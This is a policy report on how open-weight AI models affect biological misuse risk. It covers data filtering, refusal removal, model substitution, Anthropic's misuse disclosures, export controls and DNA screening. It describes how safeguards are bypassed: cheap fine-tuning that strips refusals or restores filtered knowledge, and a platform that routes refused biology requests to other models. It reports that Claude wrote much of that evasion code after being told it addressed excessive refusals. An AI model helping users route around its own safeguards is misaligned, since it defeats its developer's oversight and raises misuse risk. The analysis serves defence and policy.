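The framework also calls for the most demanding evaluation when an open-weight model exceeds the closed frontier, and for much lighter measures when the model is well below it. This creates a similar weakness, because open-weight models could stay well below an advancing frontier for years while becoming far more dangerous. The framework's fixed red lines, which include biological risks, are meant to prevent this, but developers will notice that a model has crossed one only if they test for it.

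Another remedy is to compare every model with the same baseline. If all five developers used the model that scored 40 as the baseline and allowed a gain of at most 10 points, the fourth developer's model would fail with a gain of 12. This is equivalent to a threshold of 50, but it may be easier to agree on because developers can limit the total increase without first settling exactly which score is dangerous.

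Developers would also need to run the same tests in the same way. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes an early example, a tracker from the start-up Gray Swan that tests open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan, which funds its public evaluations independently, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Its co-founder Zico Kolter presents the tracker as a guide for organisations that want to know how an open-weight model behaves by default before hosting it. A baseline for release decisions would also have to include tests of how dangerous a model becomes after someone alters it.

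Casper and colleagues point out that altering thousands of models and testing each one would take a great deal of computing power. Tse and colleagues suggest repeating the affected tests whenever a developer makes a material change, such as a new training method or new tools. This approach would cover GLM-5.3, which has the same base as GLM-5.2 but is much better at hacking, without requiring a full set of tests for every minor update.

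A developer whose model fails has few ways to repair it, because the repair has to survive further training. The most promising method is to filter hazardous material out of the data before training begins. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that, in joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this was over ten times more effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning than defences added later. OpenAI, however, saw no visible effect from filtering gpt-oss's biology data. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the method matter, and that filtering works better on a whole scientific field than on a niche topic.

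Removing a whole field from the training data would be a serious loss for ordinary laboratories that want help with failed experiments. It might also not stop a user who supplies the missing information through a search tool. Developers also have to decide on filtering before training, so a test in the last weeks before release comes too late. By then, filtering the data properly could mean retraining the model from scratch.

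## What safeguards at the frontier alone can do

Developers use five safeguards to limit how much their models can help with dangerous biology: filtering, refusal training, classifiers, monitoring backed by account bans, and vetted access, which limits sensitive abilities to people whose identity and work the company has checked. These safeguards affect only people who use the protected model. How much they achieve depends on how well they still work once the weights are public and on which other models a blocked user could turn to.

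### Which safeguards survive a release

| Safeguard | How it works | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline dangerous requests | Every copy starts with it, but whoever holds a copy can remove it |
| Classifiers | Separate programs screen requests and answers | Nothing, unless whoever runs the copy adds new ones |
| Monitoring and bans | The host reviews activity and closes accounts | Whatever hosting companies choose to do, and nothing on private hardware |
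| Vetted access | The developer decides who may use sensitive abilities | Nothing, since anyone can download the model |
| Filtered pretraining data | The model never reads certain material | Every copy lacks that knowledge until someone trains it in or supplies it |

Frontier developers rely most on safeguards that would not carry over if a model's weights were released. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 95 per cent of frontier language models have safeguards, mostly filters that run while the model is in use. Only 1.4 per cent of other AI models for biology, such as those that design proteins, have any safeguards.

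Anyone with the weights can remove trained-in refusals cheaply, and Transformer reports that thousands of open-weight models without them are already online.

The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run vetted access programmes. Classifiers mostly judge the text of a request, but a vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask the same question about a failed experiment, so vetting users helps tell them apart. Steph Guerra of RAND favours this kind of managed access over blanket prohibitions, and points out that researchers already use human genome data under similar arrangements.

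A developer could give the weights only to verified users, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel suggest for some high-stakes fields in Transformer. Such a model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, and one leaked copy would end the developer's control. The developer could instead confine sensitive knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, remove that part before publishing the model, and keep the full version for vetted users.

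### How well filtering lasts

The strongest evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). UK AISI described the filtering in this joint research as over ten times more effective than defences added later. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words linked to dangerous biology, or between 8 and 9 per cent of the documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents that were harmless. The screening used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

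The filtered models did poorly on a test of harmless stand-in questions, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. When they then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats, the models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens.

In money, that is still very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate the cost of one such attack:

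- 10 hours of chip time × $5 per hour = $50

The estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. It is consistent with the tenfold advantage because other safeguards cost almost nothing to undo.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. Adding another defence after pretraining helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

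Anthropic has tried filtering on its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. This cut the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by a third, while its useful abilities remained. If guessing earned 25 per cent, for example, a score of 55 per cent would fall to 45.

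Maiwald and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from UK AISI, SecureBio and Oxford, studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and some without those from viruses, and compared the results.

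Filtering worked better as the models grew. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but practically as much on other proteins.

Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and it cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model. As model size increased twentyfold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the computing needed for the most expensive kind of recovery rose by a factor of about 30 to 80. If that trend continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested would cost very roughly $10,000 to $70,000. This is a loose extrapolation from one family of protein models, but even the upper figure is far below the seven-figure budget that OpenAI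 assumed for its attacker.

For a large language model, finding the right data may be the harder part. Most protein sequences are public, and Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting them out of their estimate. They also found that the models learned about a virus family mainly from that family's own proteins and little from those of other families. Restricting access to a small amount of sensitive data could therefore protect more than filtering alone.

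Neither study of filtered text tested troubleshooting. A filter aimed at dangerous topics would leave most ordinary laboratory technique in the training data, so a filtered model could probably still explain why a routine procedure failed. This is good for researchers, but it also means filtering may remove the most specific knowledge an attacker needs while leaving much of the general skill.

### When another model is good enough

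A safeguard on the best model stops a person only if no unguarded model is good enough for the task. Suppose the task requires a model with ability $a$. The best guarded model has ability $F$, and the best unguarded model that this person can use has ability $U$. The safeguard makes the difference only when:

$$U < a \leq F$$

If $F$ is 80 and $U$ is 70, a safeguard can stop someone whose task requires 75. The unguarded model can help with a task that requires 60, and neither model can help with one that requires 90.

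Real tasks seldom have such a sharp limit, and a weaker model may simply be wrong more often. Suppose the guarded model would correctly diagnose a failed experiment half the time, and each attempt to act on its advice takes two weeks. If attempts are independent, the average time to success is:

- Guarded model, right 50 per cent of the time: 2 attempts, or 4 weeks
- Substitute, right 40 per cent of the time: 2.5 attempts, or 5 weeks
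- Substitute, right 10 per cent of the time: 10 attempts, or 20 weeks

Losing access to the best model delays this person by one week if the substitute is nearly as good, and by sixteen weeks if it is much worse. Someone short of time, money or materials might give up when faced with the longer delay.

$U$ also depends on whether a person knows that other models exist, can run one or find a host, and can tell whether its answers are good enough. The argument against frontier safeguards is therefore strongest for skilled people with older or easier tasks, because they can judge a substitute and will often find one that suffices. It is weakest for beginners, who may believe a substitute's mistakes, when their task needs the newest abilities.

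### What Anthropic found among its users

The five cases of possible biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show substitution happening. The first began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application described sensitive virus research and suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had built in a fallback to a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

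Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator was back within days. The new version of the platform sent biology requests to more permissive models and included an automated check that failed if a request Claude normally rejects still reached Claude. Claude had written much of this code because the developer presented the job as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

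The platform's developer had already found a substitute model and set it up, so the scientists didn't have to. A substitute doesn't have to be open-weight, either. Anthropic doesn't name the models that handled the refused requests, and they may have been closed models with looser rules.

In the second case, the substitutes were Anthropic's own weaker models. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning sensitive virus experiments. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the whole exchange took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's own estimate was that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a more capable model would have given. The company could not see whether the researcher was also using other companies' models.

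The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. In one, a customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the research was explicitly about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could also help strengthen one. The other two projects used computers to design compounds with both medical and harmful uses. The classifier worked as intended when it allowed them, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were trained scientists working on something new.

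Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in fields such as biology, because it cannot reliably detect a user's intent. The company now considers trusted user programmes the only safe way to offer frontier abilities in biology. Claude Fable 5 already restricts a wide range of biology questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, which makes it more important that legitimate scientists have a working way to get access.

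Five selected cases cannot show how common such misuse is. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not regard the five cases as evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. The cases are also weak evidence about novices, since the users were working scientists, some of whom appeared to have laboratories and samples.

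### GLM-5.2 as a possible substitute

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be generally similar to GPT-5.2. OpenAI had treated gpt-5-thinking, an earlier model in the same series, as High in biology as a precaution, and it presumably did the same with GPT-5.2. The evidence does not show that anyone can now download a model with High capability in biology, or that the safeguards around GPT-5.2 have become pointless.

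An overall rating can hide large differences between subjects. In this simplified example, two models have the same average:

| Model | Mathematics | Software | Hacking | General science | Biology troubleshooting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 90 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 55 | 80 |

GLM-5.2's actual results were similarly uneven, and none of CAISI's tests measured laboratory troubleshooting.

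The High label is also a precaution, so even if GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 on every biology test, this would not prove that either model could help a novice create a threat.

It is still plausible that GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2 in biology, given how well it did in SaferAI's tests. Testing this directly would require giving both models the same troubleshooting questions under conditions where neither refuses to answer.

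If the two models do match in biology, the safeguards around GPT-5.2 kept that level of ability from unsupervised users for about six months, until the release of GLM-5.2.

### How much time safeguards buy

As open-weight models improve, a substitute for a frontier model that is too weak today may be good enough next year. Frontier safeguards therefore delay access to a given ability by roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues similarly write that, unless better safeguards appear, open-weight models might continue to spread the dual-use abilities of frontier models a few months after those models come out.

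In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer, during which society knows what people will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She was replying to a proposal to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

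Toner's argument depends on distinguishing two aims. A government may want to watch whichever models are the most advanced at the time, which stays feasible because training them takes more and more computing power. Or it may want to restrict a fixed ability, such as helping a novice with a biological weapon. That becomes harder every year, because the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. Toner thinks that something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

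She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Nothing needed to produce a fixed level of AI ability stays equally scarce over time.

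Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar argument a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They wrote that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced models, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They urged governments to also reduce the harm an ability would cause if it spread.

The length of the buffer depends on who is using the model. If $L$ is the lag for the best open-weight models and $D$ is the further delay before the ability fits a small model, then:

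$$\text{time bought} = \begin{cases} L & \text{for people who can use a large open-weight model} \\ L + D & \text{for people limited to a home computer} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a closed model first reaches some dangerous ability in January 2027. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models catch up in about four months and small models within about a year. The difference suggests a $D$ of roughly eight months.

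| | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model reaches the ability | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| A large open-weight model reaches it | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| A model for a home computer reaches it | January 2028 | September 2028 |

If Toner's "couple of years" is nearer the truth, the last date would be about January 2029.

If a defence against this ability takes ten months to build, and work starts when the closed model appears, the defence is ready in November 2027. With a lag of twelve months, that is two months before the first open-weight model with the ability appears. With a lag of four months, it is six months after that model appears, but still two months before the ability reaches home computers.

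Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of weights, and Toner supports a limited delay. Researchers can also lengthen it by predicting dangerous abilities earlier. If tests had given a clear warning in July 2026, the defence that takes ten months to build would be ready in May 2027, when the open-weight model would arrive under the shorter lag.

Toner believed in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known threats, because OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of doing so. If it began in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, large open-weight models would already have caught up, in September 2025 if they lag by four months or in May 2026 if they lag by twelve. Models that run on a home computer would have caught up in May 2026 under the shorter lag, and would do so in January 2027 under the longer one. These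 dates assume that biology follows the general pattern and that models had the ability in May 2025, which Anthropic had been unable to rule out but had not confirmed.

The substitution and time-window arguments are about the same gap, measured in ability for the first and in time for the second. At the recent rate of progress on the Virology Capabilities Test, a 4-month lag is about 3 points and a 12-month lag is about 8.

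When open-weight models lag only briefly behind the frontier and progress is steady, frontier safeguards at any moment protect only the small amount of ability that open-weight models still lack. That difference could still matter a great deal if it decides whether an experiment works.

Toner accepts that adaptation might fail. The buffer could be too short, several new threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly improve models that people have already downloaded. Something like the last happened in hacking, when further training turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

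Britain is trying to use the time by giving defenders early access. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will use frontier models to detect biological threats sooner and develop vaccines and treatments faster, according to the government announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, largely in model credits, along with trusted access to their models. Much of this work will take longer than four months, so it will help most against abilities that researchers can predict well in advance.

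### The case for guarding the frontier

A short delay is still useful, because new abilities usually appear first in closed models. If their developers dropped every safeguard, there would be no delay, and anyone with an account could use the best model for any purpose on the day of its release. The safeguards also work on each new closed model, and by the time open-weight models match it, closed models have improved again.

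People also tend to use the tool that is easiest to access. Research from the University of Cambridge found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, The Irish Times reports. The research did not concern biology, and it shows that hosted models do not stop all misuse. But it also shows that a group with strong reasons to avoid surveillance still used mainstream products, most of them closed.

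The scientists in Anthropic's disclosure used resellers and disguised connections to reach Claude, although they could have run an open-weight model without hiding anything. They apparently thought Claude was better, or at least more convenient, for much of their work. Even the platform that sent biology requests elsewhere kept using Claude for other tasks.

Hosting a model also lets a company see what its users are doing. Anthropic says this lets it observe real research programmes in a way that governments may not be able to. In one case, a researcher using Claude to write progress reports told it to keep the subject of the work vague, which revealed that there was something to hide.

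Detection requires records, but the platform in the first case relied partly on a service that keeps no data about its users' conversations. After the bans, the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through such services. Anthropic now believes it must keep some data to offer advanced biology capabilities safely, which will be unwelcome to companies and laboratories with legitimate secrets.

Guerra, of RAND, thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state weapons programme. This fits the evidence so far. But beginners, who are the easiest people to stop, gained little from having a model in the 2025 trial. Trained scientists probably gain more, and they are also better at finding a substitute and judging its answers.

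Blocking can also make detection harder. When a classifier refuses a request, the company learns that someone asked, and in Anthropic's first case that was enough to start an investigation. Once the platform began sending such requests to other models, Anthropic could no longer see them.

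## Policy choices about releases, copying and laboratory materials

Governments and companies can act when a developer publishes a model, when another developer copies or trains one, and when someone tries to use a model's advice to make biological material. Rules about publishing and training affect how quickly troubleshooting ability spreads, while controls on laboratory materials affect what a person can do with that ability, whichever model supplied it.

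### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, after reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land reported 77 signatories in *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026), and Microsoft later counted more than 270. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not.

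The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. A start-up or a university can build on an advanced model without training one itself or paying frontier prices for every task. Competition lowers costs, and customers keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier. The signatories also argue that openness can make AI safer because many researchers can look for flaws in an open-weight model and develop safeguards for it. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

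They accept that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. They use cybersecurity as their example of how open models help defenders, and do not mention biology.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban. He agreed with much of the letter and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the reverse in biology, because a sufficiently capable model might help an attacker quickly, while defending against the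 result would take years even in the best case. There was no sign of such an effect from models of that generation in the 2025 trial with novices, so his worry is mainly about later models.

OpenAI signed the letter, but its president, Greg Brockman, did not respond to it in *The Defender's Window*, an August essay on cybersecurity. He warned that open-weight models with hacking skills only a few months behind the frontier were already available, and that the next one would probably increase the threat significantly. According to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*, he was referring to GLM-5.3. Brockman urged defenders to use AI immediately and did not propose restricting such models. He described how ChatGPT had found 13 weaknesses in his personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them within about an hour. Biology has no repair that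 quick, so the letter's argument about defenders may not hold there.

### Required testing

Amodei wants mandatory pre-release tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. The letter's signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but they disagree with him about what should happen before anyone has been hurt. Waiting for evidence of harm is riskier with published weights, because nobody can withdraw them.

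American practice is looser than either position might suggest. The White House has a voluntary review of new frontier models, but open-weight models from American companies are reportedly exempt (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the letter that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open-weight developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

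Mandatory testing could give the public worst-case results for every strong release. At present, such results are public for gpt-oss and almost no other model. The direct cost to a government would be small. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation at CAISI. Its author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that officials hesitated for months before publishing the results. A testing law would therefore need deadlines for both producing and publishing results.

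Developers would have to pay for specialised data and release the weights later. They might also decide not to release the weights at all because of the test result, which would be a loss if the test was wrong.

The larger difficulty is that most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because it would benefit too. China may also restrict releases for its own reasons. Its commerce ministry has reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting exports of model weights, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Those talks concern export controls in general, so they may not lead to any biology testing.

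### The European Union's duties

The European Union already has binding rules. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open-weight models under free licences from some paperwork, but not if the model poses "systemic risk". Developers of systemic-risk models must:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against attack

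These duties also apply to developers outside Europe that offer their models there. They took effect in August 2025, with two more years to comply for models already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The Act does not prohibit publishing weights, and it does not set a test score at which publication would be prohibited.

The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six calculations for each active weight and each training token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights for each token, so it would reach the threshold at:

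- 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) = about 16 trillion tokens

That is slightly more than the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for the base model of R1. The largest new releases are therefore probably near or above the threshold, but smaller ones can fall below it and still matter. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million chip hours. If each chip averaged 400 trillion calculations a second, a plausible speed for an H100, the total would be:

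- 2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = about 3 × 10²⁴

By this estimate, the open-weight model that led on TroubleshootingBench in August 2025 used less than a third of the computing power set as the threshold. A limit based on computing power is easy to apply, but computing power is only an indirect measure of biological ability.

The Act also places few obligations on people who modify a model after its release. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they have a developer's duties only if they use roughly a third or more of the computing power used to train the original model, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

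### Delays, limits and hosts

A mandatory waiting period between announcing a model and publishing its weights would give outside testers time to examine it before release. Z.ai voluntarily waited two weeks with GLM-5.3, but a developer that does this risks losing customers to a faster rival. A rule that applied to all developers would remove that risk. Businesses would get each model a little later, and the public would gain little protection from biological misuse unless testers or health agencies used the time.

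Some proposals would go further and restrict a model that fails its tests. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) proposes a framework for biological risk in which most restrictions would apply only if the US government concluded that open-weight models posed an unacceptable risk. The author hopes that better safeguards will make the restrictions unnecessary. This approach partly addresses the letter's complaint about premature rules, but a government would still have to define "unacceptable".

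Restrictions on publishing model weights could also face a legal challenge in the United States. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

Duties on hosts could require sites that distribute model files, such as Hugging Face, to check uploads or remove versions altered for dangerous use. They could also require cloud companies that run models for customers to add classifiers and monitoring like those around closed models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, says that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

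Cloud companies do little of this checking now. Just Security found that Microsoft is the only major provider to have said publicly that it tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft says in its current documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, and it leaves their evaluation to the customer.

Duties on cloud companies would work best for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. Once a model with similar ability can run on a home computer, users no longer need a cloud company. They could also choose a host in a country without such rules. The duties would mainly burden honest customers, who would have less privacy and would sometimes find ordinary biology questions blocked.

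A ban on hosting Chinese models would be much more disruptive. Lawfare reports that the American debate has included making companies liable for hosting them, and Just Security describes an existing Commerce Department power that could bar American firms from hosting them. Chinese models handle about 61 per cent of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Businesses would have to replace these models, but anyone with a private copy could keep using it.

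### Action against copying

Both sides of the argument over the letter accept some action against unauthorised distillation. The signatories call distillation a normal technique and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying. Amodei endorses that wording, but he also wants the government to deter industrial-scale campaigns, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier.

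In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions. Sanctions could make copying expensive for companies that want to do business abroad. To justify them, a government would need evidence that a particular company had copied a particular model. Outsiders have so far seen little of the evidence behind the accusations.

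Closed-model companies could also be stricter about their customers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal because American export limits on a parent company did not cover its subsidiaries' use of AI. Google says it allows such use in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. In June, OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation.

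Even if these measures stopped all unauthorised copying, they would affect biology only indirectly. Open-weight models might lag further behind the frontier, which would give governments more time to prepare. How much further depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on copying, which is disputed. Developers could still distil from open-weight teacher models without anyone's permission.

### Export controls

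In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of chips and some closed models' weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded weights a developer had already published. The Trump administration never enforced the rule.

Events in June 2026 showed how much more control a government has over a closed model than an open one. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, with added safeguards. National Law Review reports that the order came in an unpublished letter and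 that President Macron of France warned that such sudden cut-offs would harm American AI companies too. Customers can protect themselves against another cut-off by downloading an open model, so using this power may encourage the spread of open weights.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers have published weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". Controls can't restrict files that are already public, so the two most plausible chokepoints are access to closed models that could serve as teachers and the chips needed to train the next large model.

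Amodei favours strict chip controls because he believes China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from developing highly competitive models, partly because developers can make their methods more efficient. An article in Just Security says controls may gain time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

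Chinese companies have also rented computing power in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to limit this. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company from China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese. The rule covers chips but does not restrict access to closed models.

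The limit is low compared with what frontier developers use, but high compared with what distillation needs:

- Training gpt-oss-120b: 2.1 million chip hours ÷ 750 chips = 2,800 hours, or about 117 days
- Writing DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples: 5,000 chip hours ÷ 750 chips = about 7 hours

The rule might therefore slow the training of another model like Kimi K3, but it would hardly affect someone copying reasoning into a small model or altering one that is already public.

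Data centres would have to investigate who owns their customers, and exporters would need licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the department says the rule protects sensitive technology without holding back legitimate commercial use. The rule's legal basis is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously said selling computing power was outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such sales. The rule takes effect when the government formally publishes it, which had not happened by 18 November.

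### Screening DNA orders

People who get advice from a model still need biological material. Many projects depend on DNA made to order, and a manufacturer can check an order without knowing which model, if any, the customer used. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, describes DNA synthesis, which turns a computer design into a physical molecule, as the natural place for a safeguard. The paper cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. The laboratory trial found no comparable gain. If AI helps more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work, controls on the physical steps become more valuable.

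Screening has two parts. The manufacturer compares the ordered sequence with sequences it knows to be hazardous, and it checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year and its software flags one per cent of them for a person to review:

- 1,000 flagged orders × 2 hours each = 2,000 hours a year

That is about one full-time job. Customers also wait longer for their orders and may have to reveal details of unpublished research.

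| | Main policy | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal screening framework (2024) | Tied to federal research funding. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act (December 2025) | Would make screening compulsory if the EU adopts it |
| United Kingdom | Government screening guidance (October 2024) | Voluntary |

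At the end of 2025, none of the three had a general law in force requiring every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders. Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage because they bear costs that their competitors avoid. It also makes protection depend on the least careful seller. A legal duty would address both problems within one country, but customers can order from abroad, so governments would need similar rules.

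CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that lists of known hazards will be insufficient if designing new organisms becomes easy, though it says today's most advanced AI systems are well short of that. Chan and colleagues are concerned that AI design tools could already produce sequences that work like a known hazard but do not closely resemble it. Better screening would predict what a sequence does instead of only comparing it with a list, and CSIS recommends more funding for NIST, the American standards agency. An expert who can design something new is more likely to benefit from this weakness in the lists than a novice following published work.

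Screening also cannot help when a laboratory already has the material it needs, so other controls have to cover equipment, stored samples and private laboratories. The Counterfactual describes a January 2026 raid on an illegal laboratory in a Las Vegas house, which was linked to one that officials had found in California three years earlier. Officials had known of possible Las Vegas connections since then, but they found this laboratory only after a separate tip.

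### RAND's layered strategy

In August 2026 RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a study led by Steph Guerra, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The study recommends nine measures against a large-scale attack that uses AI. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the measures aim to manage access to dangerous information, keep materials away from attackers, detect misuse early and deter people from trying. Guerra says that most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed, but that AI's biological abilities are advancing very fast.

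Layers help because someone who gets past one may fail at another. If layer $i$ stops a fraction $s_i$ of attempts, and the layers work independently, the fraction that gets through is:

$$P = \prod_{i}(1 - s_i)$$

Three layers that each stop 70 per cent of attempts would let through 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent. Suppose one of them is the safeguards around AI models and an open-weight release makes it useless. The other two would let through 9 per cent, more than three times as many, but would still stop 91 per cent.

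In practice, layers of safeguards are not independent, because someone skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the others. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, by Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, describes a workshop whose participants looked for such problems by listing what each measure depends on, how it might fail and what it would cost.

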